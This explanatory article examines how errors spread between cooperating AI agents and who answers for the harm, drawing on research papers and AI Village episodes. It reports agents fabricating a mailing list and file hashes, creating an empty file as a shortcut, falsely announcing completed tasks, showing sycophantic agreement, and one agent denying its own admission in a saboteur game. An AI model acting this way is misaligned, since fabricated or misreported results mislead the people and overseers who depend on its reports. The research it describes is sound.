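# Error propagation and diffuse responsibility among cooperating AI agents

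## How agents pass information to one another, and what can go wrong

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop, planning a step, acting through tools such as a web search or a database query, and observing the result before planning the next step. A multi-agent system consists of two or more agents that exchange messages or share files while working on a common task. Companies build these systems because a single agent can handle only so much text at once and several agents can search, write or test in parallel. The drawback is that most agents never see most of the evidence. They work from one another's claims, plans and status reports, and often act on them without checking.

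When one agent passes a wrong claim to another, the mistake can reappear in a purchase order or a public notice, even if the agent that produced the document did its own part of the work correctly. Error propagation occurs when other agents adopt one agent's error, whether the error then shrinks, persists or grows. An agent adopts a claim when it uses the claim as a premise for its next step, not when it only repeats the claim or rejects it.

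### What an agent has to go on

An agent works only from what its model learned in training and from its context, which is all the text available to it when it produces its next output. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists the usual contents: system instructions (standing orders from the developer), tools, external data and the message history. Messages from other agents also go into the context. Its space is limited, and Anthropic reports that models recall its contents less accurately as it fills, so engineers keep trimming it. One common method is to have the model summarise a long history and start afresh from the summary, which risks losing details whose importance appears only later.

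Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, set the loop out formally ("LLM" stands for large language model). The world has a true state, s, which the agent cannot observe directly. The agent keeps a belief state, b, which is its working picture of the world, and at step t it produces a plan from that picture and its goal, g:

p_t = Φ(b_t, g)

The formula does not include the true state, s_t, which affects the agent only indirectly, through feedback and partial observations that update its belief, b_t, after each action. In a multi-agent system, each agent also broadcasts messages to its neighbours, so an agent's belief depends partly on the beliefs of others. A plan can be reasonable given b_t and still be wrong about s_t.

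### Four routes between agents

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working system in which a lead agent (generally called an orchestrator) divides a user's question into parts and creates subagents to research them. Each subagent has a separate context.

The lead agent first sends each subagent a task description in a direct message. Short descriptions caused problems early on. When the lead agent wrote something like "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent looked into the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

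Subagents report their findings to the lead agent as summaries. A subagent may use tens of thousands of tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) and return a summary of 1,000 to 2,000. The lead agent combines the summaries and decides whether the question needs more research. If it then briefs another agent, that agent works from a summary of summaries of the web pages.

Persistent memory is a third route, which an agent can use to pass information to itself later as well as to other agents. The lead agent in Anthropic's system saved its plan to memory at the start, because the system would cut off any context longer than 200,000 tokens. An agent reading its own old note is in much the same position as one reading another agent's message, because it has the conclusion but not the reasoning behind it.

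Shared files avoid some of this. Anthropic recommends that subagents store long outputs in a file system and pass the lead agent only a reference, which reduces what its engineers call the "game of telephone", in which a message changes as it is passed along. A file keeps the original wording, but it may change after an agent reads it, leaving that agent with an outdated version. Anthropic's lead agents avoided part of this problem by waiting for each batch of subagents to finish before continuing, and the company expected that letting agents run concurrently would create new problems with state consistency and error propagation.

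All four routes include a handoff, the point at which one agent's output becomes another agent's input. Google's Agent2Agent and Anthropic's Model Context Protocol now standardise how software frames, addresses and transports the messages passed at a handoff. *PCM* (2026), which proposes a further protocol, points out that neither protocol specifies whether the receiving agent should believe what a message reports.

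### One handoff, step by step

Suppose a company that supplies school kitchens runs one agent to check stock, one to coordinate, and one to place orders. On Monday 9 March, the stock agent queries the warehouse database about oat milk. The result shows 340 litres on hand in the north warehouse, a last count date of 3 March, and a note from the person who counted: "two pallets unlabelled, figure estimated".

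The stock agent has forty products to report on, and for this one it writes, "Oat milk: 340 litres in the north warehouse." That is a fair summary, but it omits the date of the count, so the figure reads as Monday's stock. It also omits any doubt about the figure, so a reader can't tell a careful count from a guess.

The coordinating agent compares the forty lines with the week's menus, which call for 300 litres, and sends the ordering agent a brief: "Oat milk is covered this week. Order the items below." Nothing in the ordering agent's context gives the stock figure or mentions the warehouse, database or count it came from. The ordering agent orders no oat milk, and the kitchens run out on Thursday because one of the unlabelled pallets held rice milk.

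A supervisor reading the agents' output in this story would have flagged nothing. *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) offers a general account of why. Before an agent commits to an answer, its internal state may hold several candidates that are nearly tied, but it passes on only one. A confident choice and one close to a coin toss can therefore produce the same message, and the receiving agent learns what was decided without learning how fragile the decision was. The message may even gain credibility from its form (the "laundering" of the title), since a complete database command looks ready to execute and a filled-in field looks as if somebody had validated it.

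Shi and colleagues also distinguish between one agent passing on its doubt and the next agent estimating that doubt afresh. The ordering agent could work out for itself that "covered" is the sort of statement that is sometimes wrong, but not that the trouble lay with two pallets. For the same reason, a confidence score alone is only a partial remedy. An ordering agent that received "70 per cent sure" would know to be careful but still couldn't tell whether to repeat the query or send someone to look at the labels.

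A missing source also makes a claim harder to trace afterwards. In *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cao and Dou (2026) observe that once agents have rephrased and expanded a claim a few times, it becomes hard to tell what a later agent inherited from what it added. A claim's provenance is the record of where it came from, when, on what evidence, and through which agents it passed. In the oat milk example, the claim has no provenance by Thursday unless the company kept logs.

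### False, misread, or out of date

The shortage on Thursday looks the same from the kitchens whatever caused it, but three quite different faults could lie behind it.

A claim may be false before an agent passes it on. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025), a guide for organisations from the Gradient Institute in Australia, describes a hypothetical case in which a forecasting agent misreads 10.5K units on a bar chart as 105K. The agents for purchasing, production and transport then do their jobs properly, but with a figure ten times too high. The estimate of 340 litres is another example.

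Miscommunication occurs when the receiver understands a claim differently from how the sender meant it, which can happen even when the claim is correct. In another of their hypothetical cases, an agent that manages a power grid reports during a blackout that a substation is now "stable", meaning that it is out of immediate danger but not ready for a full load. The agent that writes public announcements takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents that they can use power normally. They do, and the substation fails again, even though the original report was accurate and would have passed a fact-check.

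A correct claim may also go stale if circumstances change after an agent reads or sends it and before another agent acts on it. Suppose the warehouse did hold 340 litres on Monday morning, but a van took 200 of them to another customer at noon. Every agent understood the original figure correctly, and only checking the warehouse again after noon would have revealed the problem.

The distinction matters because a remedy for one fault may do nothing for another. Better evidence at the source helps against a false claim, and a shared definition of "stable" against a misreading, while a stale figure calls for a timestamp and a fresh query. All three are honest faults. (An attacker can plant a false message on purpose, but that is a problem for computer security.)

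### Why a message from upstream tends to pass as settled

Reid and colleagues write that a human colleague might stop and query a dubious result, but the receiving agent "typically accepts the flawed input uncritically". This is an informed generalisation, which they assert and illustrate with an invented supply chain. How often it holds must depend on the model and its instructions, but there are reasons to expect it.

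One problem is the format of the messages. A message from another agent arrives as ordinary text, in the same context as the developer's instructions and the results of the receiving agent's own tools. Much software labels the text with its sender, but the label doesn't show whether the sender checked anything.

Training probably adds to this. Developers train language models to follow the instructions in their context and reward them for completing the task. Many messages between agents combine a report with an instruction, as in "Oat milk is covered this week. Order the items below." An agent that follows the instruction accepts the report without considering that it might be false. This explanation is plausible but has not been demonstrated. Reid and colleagues point to the related problem of sycophancy, models' tendency to agree at the expense of accuracy, which becomes more serious when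 agents can see one another's answers and conform.

The ordering agent may also have no way to query the warehouse, because designers give agents separate contexts and often separate tools. If it does have access, checking every line repeats the work that the division of labour was supposed to save.

Agents don't inevitably accept what other agents send them. A developer can instruct an agent to check what it receives, and Reid and colleagues note that several agents voting on an answer can sometimes correct one agent's mistake. They also hold that agents are more likely to reinforce one another's errors when no one has assigned an agent the job of critic or verifier.

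### Nobody's job, and nobody's fault

Responsibility is diffuse when several parties contributed to an outcome, but none clearly had a duty to prevent it and none is clearly accountable for it. Either of these last two conditions can hold without the other.

Before any harm occurs, each party may assume that another will check. The team that built the stock agent expects the coordinating agent to catch odd figures, while the team behind the ordering agent assumes that everything in its brief has already been checked. Shi and colleagues describe a handoff as a transfer of "operational responsibility" along with the information, so the receiver must now execute, verify or revise the decision. If the sender doesn't pass on its doubts with the decision, the receiver lacks the information it needs to carry out that responsibility.

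After the harm, it may be impossible to single out any party fairly. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), the political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands. He argued that many officials contribute in many ways to a modern state's decisions, which makes it difficult to ascribe moral responsibility to any of them. The usual answers assign responsibility either to whoever is in charge or to the group as a whole, and he thought that both distort what responsibility means. He proposed that we keep looking for responsible individuals. In *The Problem of Many Hands* (2004), he wrote that people are responsible for outcomes insofar as they cause them and do not act in ignorance or under compulsion.

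Thompson's *Designing Responsibility* (2017) applies the test to organisations and rejects the excuse "If I hadn't done it, someone else would have." If the excuse works for one person, it works for each of the others, and then nobody is responsible. The assumption that someone else will check is similar, though it concerns failing to check rather than doing something another person would have done anyway. It fails in a similar way once everyone relies on it.

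Thompson was writing about people, and his test fits AI agents imperfectly. An agent can certainly be a cause, but ignorance and compulsion are excuses for someone who might have known better or refused, and it is doubtful that a language model could have done either. That part of the test seems to apply to the people around the agents, including the builders and the principals (the persons or organisations on whose behalf the agents act). Finding the agent whose step caused a failure is therefore a separate task from finding the principal who answers for it. Thompson's standard for people is demanding, since an executive can be responsible for a mistake he or she did not foresee if he or she should have known that mistakes of that kind were probable. A manager at the catering company could hardly plead ignorance of the pallets if everyone in the trade knows that stock counts go wrong.

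Even a strict standard can't be applied without records. In *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, Solozobov (2026) argues, from analysis without case evidence, that systems of agents scatter a decision, the evidence for it and the responsibility for it together, so an organisation may have met every formal requirement and still be unable to reconstruct what happened. Thompson concedes that even after investigators have given each person a due share of the blame, the harm may be far larger than those shares combined.

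He therefore proposed assigning some of the responsibility in advance, by naming particular people to oversee how an organisation works and to answer for defects they fail to correct. These people should be independent of those they oversee but also know the organisation well, and he admitted that the two requirements are in tension. He also admitted that this responds to the problem of many hands by involving more people. At the catering company, someone would be made responsible for making sure the stock counts were checked before the agents placed their first order.

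## The mailing list that never existed: a false claim in the AI Village

The AI Village is an experiment in which language models from several companies pursue a shared goal while anyone can watch. AI Digest, a project of the non-profit Sage, runs it. Each agent has its own computer, internet access, an email account and a memory file, and they share a group chat. In May 2025 four agents took on the goal of writing a story and celebrating it with 100 people in person. After two early replacements, the team consisted of OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They ran for two hours each weekday, and human visitors could write in the chat.

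AI Digest's *Season 2 Recap* describes what happened when the agents began looking for guests. o3 told Sonnet to look up a mailing list of 93 people, but o3 had made the list up. Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. All four agents then spent four days trying to recover the list, although several humans repeatedly told them it had never existed. Opus eventually tried to "rebuild" it from its own mailbox, which produced a list of the four agents and the Village's helpdesk. Sonnet's version also included three venues, and o3 later added some local media outlets. On the fourth day the agents gave up and accepted that there had never been a list.

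In *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, AI Digest's review of the year, Tekofsky estimates that the false claim took up more than eight hours of every agent's time. The agents ran for two hours a day, so this was the equivalent of all their time for more than four days. The party went ahead anyway, and 23 people came to Dolores Park in San Francisco on 18 June.

The accounts differ on some details. The recap places the search after the agents settled on a park, but AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person* dates it to a week before. A language model compiled that day-by-day record, which carries a warning about possible errors. In the recap the agents stop by themselves, but according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a human had to step in to end the search. The paper's retelling draws on AI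 Digest's publications, so it doesn't independently confirm the story.

### From a request to a file

Nobody knows why o3 invented the list, but *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a November 2025 post from AI Village, gives one possible explanation. When o3 lacked information, it often made up a plausible placeholder, such as a name and password for a Twitter account. When its memory file was later condensed into a summary, the summary could omit that the placeholder was fake. AI Digest found this habit in none of the other models in the Village. The 93 contacts may have begun as a placeholder too, though no one has traced them to one.

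The post also reports no case in which o3 stated an intention to lie, which is the main reason for treating the list as an honest error. However, Tekofsky describes a later review of 109,000 summaries of the agents' reasoning, which found 64 cases where an agent said it would fabricate something and then did so.

Sonnet's step did more to preserve the claim. The request to "look up the list" implied that a list existed, much as the brief to the ordering agent included the claim that oat milk was covered. Since there was no list, the only correct response was to say so. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026), a paper on agents that set up software projects, explains that researchers deliberately give agents impossible tasks because any reported success must then come from an unintended shortcut. Sonnet's task was impossible by accident, and the empty file was its shortcut.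 The paper also warns that an agent that hides a failure can introduce errors that nobody detects.

It could have searched the shared drive and reported that it found nothing, or asked o3 where the 93 addresses had come from. Such objections seem to have been rare. AI Digest's *o3*, a profile of the agent, counts 192 requests that o3 made to others during its seven months in the Village. The recipients agreed to 96 per cent and followed through on 71 per cent. These figures suggest that a request with a false premise had a good chance of being accepted. They don't prove that anyone was gullible, since many of the requests were presumably sensible and o3 agreed to all 51 requests that others made to it.

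Until Sonnet created a file, the only evidence for the list was o3's word. The file was in a place where the agents kept real work, and Reid and colleagues write that every agent that came across it took its existence as proof. They add that the claim spread through the file without anyone having to send a message. But Sonnet had created the file because of what o3 said, so it was not further evidence that the list existed. An agent could have worked this out by checking who created the file and when.

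Opening the file should also have raised doubts, since it contained no addresses. The file's name may have weakened those doubts. An "export" is a copy of data held elsewhere, so an empty one looks like a failed copy, and the obvious next step is to look for the original.

o3 then supplied more evidence of the same kind. According to the day-by-day record, it reported SHA-256 hashes for files that were not there. A SHA-256 hash is a string of 64 characters that a program computes from a file's contents, and people use it to confirm that two copies are identical. Quoting one implies that the sender has the file. A language model can write 64 plausible characters without any file at all, however, and the others could have exposed this by asking for the file and computing the hash again.

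### Four days of correction

A search can't easily show that something never existed. Each failure to find the list was just as consistent with the agents having lost it as with o3 having made it up. o3 was inclined to the first sort of explanation. In a later exercise, it listed among its weaknesses a tendency to blame outside faults, such as glitches in Google Drive, before questioning its own approach.

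The agents' memory files made the false claim harder to correct. Kozobarich, who followed the Village as an outside observer, describes how these files work in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*. After 40 actions, an agent decides what to add to its file, which it condenses when it grows too long and rereads at the start of the next session. Like other summaries, these files can leave out doubts. A spectator correcting the claim in the chat therefore had to override notes that four agents had each written in their own files. The agents also had to record the correction in those files, or it would be lost by the next session.

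The operators reached the same diagnosis. Ten days after the recorded date of the search, the agents were convinced that their sign-up form had lost people's responses. Adam Binksmith of AI Digest told them this was wrong and explained where he thought the idea came from: "one of you hallucinated that and then you all recorded it to your memory". Three days later, Opus opened the form and found eight real sign-ups.

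A correction may not stop a false claim even when it reaches an agent's memory file. In autumn 2025 the charity Heifer International turned down a benefits-screening tool that the agents had built. Claude Sonnet 4.5 told the others that the charity had "validated" the tool. Claude Opus 4.1 had received its own rejection and understood it correctly, and AI Village found both the rejection and Sonnet's claim in Opus's memory. Opus later told outsiders that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

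The agents also had reason to doubt the humans who corrected them about the list, because the corrections came through the same open chat in which other visitors encouraged them to look at pictures of cats. Kozobarich recounts a similar incident in which agents spent a day searching for a document they had hallucinated. When humans told them it didn't exist, the agents took this as gaslighting and pointed to their logs, which proved only that they had searched.

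Models from three companies all believed that the same nonexistent list was real. Mixing models helps when several of them might make the same mistake independently, but here only o3 made the mistake, and the other three got it from o3, from the file and from their own notes. A different model would have helped if it had checked for itself, but all of them showed what Tekofsky calls "sycophantic agreement". Reid and colleagues conclude that diversity can blunt such a cascade without preventing it. They also note that current tests of conformity measure how readily an agent switches to a wrong answer, but not how firmly it holds that answer afterwards. The problem during those four days was mostly that the agents held on to the wrong answer.

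### Work reported as done

Sonnet's file made a failed search look like a result. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that claimed success outright. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts, a chat server and the ability to run commands on their own machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task when the state of the system showed otherwise.

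In their first case, a researcher emailed a fictional password to an agent called Ash, which she did not own, asked it to keep the secret, and later asked it to delete the email. Ash had no tool for deleting emails. She kept pressing, and after she had twice approved a reset of its whole email setup, Ash carried it out and announced that the secret was gone. The reset had only wiped the setup on Ash's own machine. The message was still on the mail provider's server, and the owner saw it in the mailbox. Ash could not check this because the reset had cut off its access to the mail.

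The false report then spread. At its owner's request, Ash wrote about the previous day on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, under the slogan "Nuclear options work". A day later, people outside the laboratory told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on a list of "arrests" for having "accessed and deleted" a confidential password. That agent objected to the deletion but apparently never doubted that it had happened.

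Shapira and colleagues looked for single counterexamples and did not estimate how often agents do this. The researcher was also testing Ash, but nobody asked it to claim a success it hadn't achieved.

### Who was responsible for the lost days

The simplest answer is to blame o3, because there would have been nothing to search for if it hadn't invented the list. AI Digest partly took this view when it removed o3 in November 2025, after what Tekofsky describes as months of spreading hallucinated information. But the invention would have wasted only one chat message if Sonnet had replied that it could find no list.

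That puts some of the responsibility on Sonnet, which had the easiest opportunity to stop the error and instead created a file for the list. In its defence, it was trying to carry out a colleague's request, and it never said that the file contained any names. By the second day, the agents that went on searching had far more evidence than Sonnet did: an empty file, a string of failed searches and several humans telling them to stop. If an agent could be blamed at all, ignorance would be a poor excuse by then. But each agent also began every session with a note in its own memory that the list was real.

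The case against the operators rests on what they knew. Two weeks before the search, Binksmith had told another agent, o4-mini, to stop making things up because this would confuse the other agents. AI Digest evidently knew that such mistakes were probable, which is enough to meet Thompson's standard for executives. It had also built the memory system and the open chat, and it could presumably have deleted the file. Its defence, which a company running such a team for paying customers could not use, is that the Village exists to show what agents do when people mostly leave them alone, and that the only loss was the agents' time.

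The case for holding the operators responsible is the strongest, since they were the only party considered that could be held accountable. Little of the dispute is about missing facts, because AI Digest published the agents' messages and everyone agrees on who invented the mailing list and who made the file. But no agent had the job of confirming a claim before the other three started work on it.

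### Whether newer models do the same

One episode shows that a mixed team can hold on to a false claim for days despite direct correction, but not how often that happens. It also doesn't show which factor mattered most, because nobody reran the four days without the file or with the memories wiped. Tekofsky calls the Village's events "existence proofs" and points out that the Village has only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory, so a habit of o3's might come from the model or from its notes.

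Her review, from February 2026, reports progress. GPT-5.2 had not invented resources in the way o3 did, and agents from late 2025 were generally more truthful, but they still readily believed one another. Davis (2025), in *The Best Lack All Conviction*, describes a November day when Claude Sonnet 4.5 announced that a reader's comment, which Claude Opus 4.5 had answered, did not seem to exist. Sonnet had looked on its own blog, but the comment was on Opus's. Opus checked but misread the page, concluded that it had hallucinated its reply and published an essay saying so. Unlike the contact list, the comment was real, but the agents convinced themselves that it wasn't.

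Something similar happened in a game where some agents were secret saboteurs. Kozobarich reports that Sonnet 4.5 let slip in the chat that it was one of them, then denied having said it. Claude Opus 4.6 produced the timestamped log, but by the end of the day the group had lost confidence in its own records, and the agent that first noticed the slip had apologised for spreading unverified information.

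*When AIs Enable Each Other's Misperceptions*, by floomf2653, gives a more recent example. In August 2026, by this account, Opus 4.5 came across messages it had sent the day before, did not recognise them, and decided that someone had impersonated it. Another agent, GLM-5.2, had been warning the team about a pressure campaign and accepted the story because it fitted those warnings. The account is one viewer's reading of the recordings. The agents also had some reason for suspicion, since there had been a real break-in to a colleague's account that week.

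There is also evidence that agents catch each other's errors. AI Digest's *GPT-5.5*, a profile written by a language model, describes an agent that joined in April 2026 and repeatedly caught other agents' outdated numbers and misattributed claims. In one shared project, a script had been reporting the wrong number of entries without anyone noticing, and GPT-5.5 wrote a replacement that counted the entries directly.

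## Messages that are misread: two agents and one map

The mailing list in the AI Village never existed, but an agent can also mislead a colleague about something real by having the right information and describing it wrongly. *The Collaboration Tax* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two copies of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to agree on a route across a seven-by-seven street map. Each copy saw only part of the map. Agent 1 saw one-way streets and open squares but no walls, so it relied on Agent 2 to tell it where the walls were.

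The agents referred to squares by row and column, counting from zero, so (3,1) means row 3, column 1. Early in the conversation, Agent 2 listed eight walls with the two numbers swapped. Its own grid had a wall at (3,1), for example, but its message put that wall at (1,3). Here are three of the walls, marked A, B and C, with S for the start and G for the goal:

```
     Agent 2's own grid         The map from its message

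     0 1 2 3 4 5 6              0 1 2 3 4 5 6
  0  S . . . . . .           0  S . . . . . C
  1  . . . . . . .           1  . . . A . . .
  2  . . . . B . .           2  . . . . . . .
  3  . A . . . . .           3  . . . . . . .
  4  . . . . . . .           4  . . B . . . .
  5  . . . . . . .           5  . . . . . . .
  6  C . . . . . G           6  . . . . . . G
```

Six of the eight walls ended up in the wrong place. Swapping the coordinates did not move the other two, at (1,1) and (3,3), or the start at (0,0) and the goal at (6,6). Comparing the start and goal, which both agents could see, would therefore not have revealed the swap. Agent 1 corrected some coordinates in its next message but never questioned the walls. It then checked the route step by step, but the route was already based on the misplaced walls. An agent planning from the map on the right would avoid (1,3), where there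 is no wall, and might walk into the real wall at (3,1).

Each of the false walls that Sun and colleagues call fabricated matches a real wall with its numbers reversed, so this looks more like miscommunication than invention. The trouble came from mixing two ways of writing coordinates. The scoring program for route puzzles tries 16 ways of reading them, so the pair could have used any one of these throughout, including column first, without penalty.

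### What it costs to share a puzzle

Sun and colleagues designed 32 types of puzzle for a single model to solve when it has all the information, then divided each puzzle so that neither half was enough. They tested 11 models from seven providers, ranging from small ones such as GPT-4.1 nano to GPT-5. Two copies of the same model received one half each and could exchange messages for up to 50 rounds. Each pair made 50 attempts at each type of puzzle, and a program scored the answers from 0 to 1. The "collaboration tax" for model M on task T is the difference between two average scores:

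tax(M, T) = s_alone(M, T) − s_pair(M, T)

s_alone is the score of one agent with the whole puzzle, and s_pair is the score of two copies of that agent with half each. A gap between the scores could arise simply because the two halves are hard to fit together. To test this, the researchers also gave a single agent both halves without combining them first.

| Average score, all 11 models | Spatial puzzles (mazes, routes) | Relational puzzles (family trees, networks) | Constraint puzzles (schedules, seating) |
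|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, whole puzzle | 0.748 | 0.897 | 0.867 |
| One agent, both halves | 0.699 | 0.869 | 0.841 |
| Two agents, half each | 0.426 | 0.697 | 0.738 |

Fitting the halves together lowered a single agent's score by less than 0.05. Doing this with a partner reduced the score by another 0.10 to 0.27, which was at least 80 per cent of the total loss in every category. On average, pairs scored 28 per cent lower than the same model alone, and 44 per cent lower on spatial puzzles.

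The loss was smaller for more capable models. The weakest lost about half their solo score, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did better in pairs than alone on the constraint puzzles. Newer models may therefore lose less than these averages suggest. The experiment tested only pairs solving puzzles with checkable answers, so its percentages may not apply to an office or a software project.

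Sun and colleagues trace the failures to missing steps. Successful pairs usually took four: they stated only facts that one of them had (grounding), asked for facts they lacked (querying), wrote out the combined picture (integration) and recomputed the answer before accepting it (re-derivation). A language model judged whether each conversation included these steps, and four human experts who relabelled 100 conversations agreed with it reasonably well. Two or more steps were missing in 67 per cent of the failed runs.

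In the street-map run, only grounding failed. The agents asked a question, combined their views and checked the route. Re-derivation was missing in a different maze, where one DeepSeek agent drew a combined map with a wall at (3,4), stated in the same message that (3,4) was open, and ended the conversation before its partner could reply.

Adding an instruction for each of the four steps recovered about 38 per cent of the loss, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 52. One instruction required agents to give a source for every figure, such as "from my view". That would probably not have helped the street-map pair, because Agent 2 could have written "from my view" beside every swapped wall in good faith. Recomputing seems more likely to have helped, provided that Agent 2 had traced the route on its original grid. On spatial puzzles, the four instructions together recovered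 27 per cent of the loss, but only about 2 per cent without the one on recomputing. Both estimates are imprecise.

### Questions nobody asked

Researchers had already noticed that agents seldom ask each other for what they need. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, first posted in March 2025) examined 1,642 runs of seven multi-agent frameworks. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen2.5 and CodeLlama, all now old. The paper's Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST) sorts failures into 14 types. Failing to ask for clarification made up 6.8 per cent of the failures, and withholding information less than 1 per cent. Both occurred in a run where one agent had to log in using a phone number as the username. Another agent knew this but didn't mention it, and the first agent didn't ask.

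Withholding may be more common than this suggests. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST came from systems whose agents shared an orchestrator and a workspace, which presumably left them less to withhold. *Training LLMs for Multi-Agent Collaboration with Verifiable Information Rewards* (2026) applied MAST's definitions to small Qwen and Gemma models on tasks where agents held private facts. A language model acting as judge found withholding in 18.5 per cent of the conversations, though this isn't directly comparable with MAST's figure, which is a share of failures. Training made the agents less likely to ignore their partners or to proceed without clarification, but withholding barely changed, at 18.7 per cent.

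Agents may misunderstand each other more often than they fail to share information. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) covers 456 runs with a communication failure. In 98 of them, agents interpreted the task, its terms or the required answer differently. In 29, they shared information poorly.

Meiklejohn (2026), in *Getting Up to Speed on Multi-Agent Systems, Part 4*, argues that better instructions don't fix the failures between agents listed in MAST. Meiklejohn also cites Silo-Bench, a set of experiments from March 2026 in which agents exchanged the right information but couldn't combine it, and concludes that the underlying problem is reasoning. Sun and colleagues' results suggest otherwise on both points, because a single agent combined the halves nearly as well as it solved the whole puzzle, and instructions recovered over a third of the loss. Silo-Bench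 used different tasks and larger teams, so both findings could be right.

### Two readings of the same screen

Agents can disagree even when nothing is hidden from either of them. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents in which a planner sets short-term goals and an actor chooses the moves. In one example from Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a grid, the actor misread a box as being one column further right than it was. It pushed the box right twice, when it should have pushed right and then up. The box got stuck, although the planner had read its position correctly.

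To detect such disagreements, the researchers had both agents fill in the same short form about what they saw, without seeing each other's answers, and a program compared the forms. In 85 per cent of the failed runs they analysed, the agents differed on at least one answer at some point. The actor departed from the planner's goal in 31 per cent, and weak planning or execution played a part in 8 per cent.

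The 85 per cent is less striking than it looks, because a long run gives agents many chances to disagree. Two copies of Claude Opus 5 disagreed at 26.5 per cent of handoffs when they worked from screenshots. At that rate, if handoffs were independent, 84 per cent of runs with six handoffs would contain at least one disagreement, whether they succeeded or failed. Much of the difficulty also came from reading images. When the agents worked from text descriptions instead, the rate fell from 26.5 to 9.6 per cent for Opus 5, and from 41.6 to 2.5 per cent for two copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

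The researchers' interventions give better evidence that misreadings cause failures. When they gave GPT-5.6 Sol, the actor, a goal it could not carry out, it returned control to the planner in only 0.4 per cent of cases. It went ahead instead of reporting a problem, much as Sonnet did with the mailing list. When it had the relevant facts about the position, it returned control in 94.5 per cent of cases.

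They also tried telling both agents where their forms differed, without saying which agent was right, and letting them discuss it. This raised the success rate on MiniGrid, a collection of grid-based tasks, from 38.6 to 54.4 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol paired with the related GPT-5.6 Terra.

The method's main limitation is that two agents that misread a box in the same way will produce matching forms. Li and colleagues accept that consistency doesn't ensure correctness. In Sokoban tests with models they had trained to resolve disagreements, the agents agreed on the true position after discussion in 78 to 94 per cent of comparisons, depending on the models. In the rest, they either still disagreed or agreed on something false. The street-map agents would have passed this check as soon as Agent 1 accepted the walls, even though both forms would have shown six walls in the wrong place.

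### Right answers from a wrong record

A team can also answer correctly while its shared record is wrong. In *Right Answers, Wrong States*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this with medical cases and disaster reports. They divided the facts of each case among several agents and planted false facts both in one agent's evidence and in notes that all the agents could read. They then scored the team's answer to a question, the accuracy of the record it produced, and whether it could identify the agent with the false evidence.

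Across seven models and three sets of cases, the teams answered 64.7 per cent of the questions correctly, but they scored 43.1 per cent for their records and identified the misled agent 14.3 per cent of the time. The gap between answers and records was sometimes wider with a stronger model. On one medical set, GPT-5 answered 86.2 per cent of the questions correctly but scored 33.2 per cent for its records.

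These results depend on planted errors, but teams also lose information when every fact is true. Dividing the facts among agents reduced GPT-4o's score for its records by about 34 per cent, compared with its score when it had all the facts. Its score for answers fell by only 7 to 12 per cent.

This is because most questions draw on only part of a record. A false note about a patient's allergies may not affect the answer to a question about a broken wrist, but it matters once somebody prescribes a drug. In the medical cases, the planted facts appeared in 14 to 19 per cent of the explanations for correct answers and in 61 to 72 per cent of those for wrong ones.

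Wan and colleagues then took 100 medical cases in which the answer was right but the record still contained false facts. They asked a model to write a broader assessment from each record, including a diagnosis and the next steps in treatment. In 43 cases, the resulting plan conflicted with one based on the true facts. Two plans based on the same record might sometimes differ, so the false facts may not account for all 43. Even so, a developer who tests only a team's answers could easily miss errors that the next agent will use as premises.

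In the proposed remedy, ReGround, the agents first resolve conflicts in their own evidence without seeing the shared notes. The system then checks the notes one fact at a time, removes what the evidence doesn't support, and answers from the corrected record. On the same medical set, this raised GPT-5's score for its records from 33.2 to 78.7 per cent, while its score for answers rose only from 86.2 to 88.9 per cent.

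### What a structured handoff would catch

One way to reduce misreadings is to replace free prose with a structured handoff, in which a schema specifies a message's fields, which of them are required, and the type, unit and allowed values of each. An ordinary program can then reject any message that breaks these rules. Hospitals have long used a similar idea when staff hand over patients. *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites two standard formats, I-PASS and SBAR, that spare staff from relying on memory.

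A schema catches more errors when it covers more of the message. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends fields for the sender, receiver, time and type of message, but leaves the content as free text, so Agent 2's list of walls would pass unchanged.

A stricter schema could require a row and a column for each wall, both whole numbers from 0 to 6. The false wall at (1,3) and the real one at (3,1) would both pass, because swapping the numbers on a square map always keeps them within range. If the map had seven rows and twelve columns, swapping the numbers for a wall in column 9 would put it in row 9, and the program would reject it. Having to write "row" beside a number might have stopped Agent 2 from making the mistake, but the program could not have detected it.

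The same reasoning applies to other cases, including some from earlier sections:

| Misreading or omission | Possible rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Row and column swapped on the street map | Both numbers from 0 to 6 | Passes as valid |
| Username that should be a phone number | Digits only | Caught |
| "Stable" taken to mean fully repaired | Choose "out of danger" or "ready for full load" | Ambiguity removed |
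| 10.5K units read as 105K | Whole number of units | Passes, unless the schema sets a maximum |
| Oat milk figure without a count date | Date required | Caught |
| Box placed one column too far right | Column within the grid | Passes, but a second agent's form may expose it |

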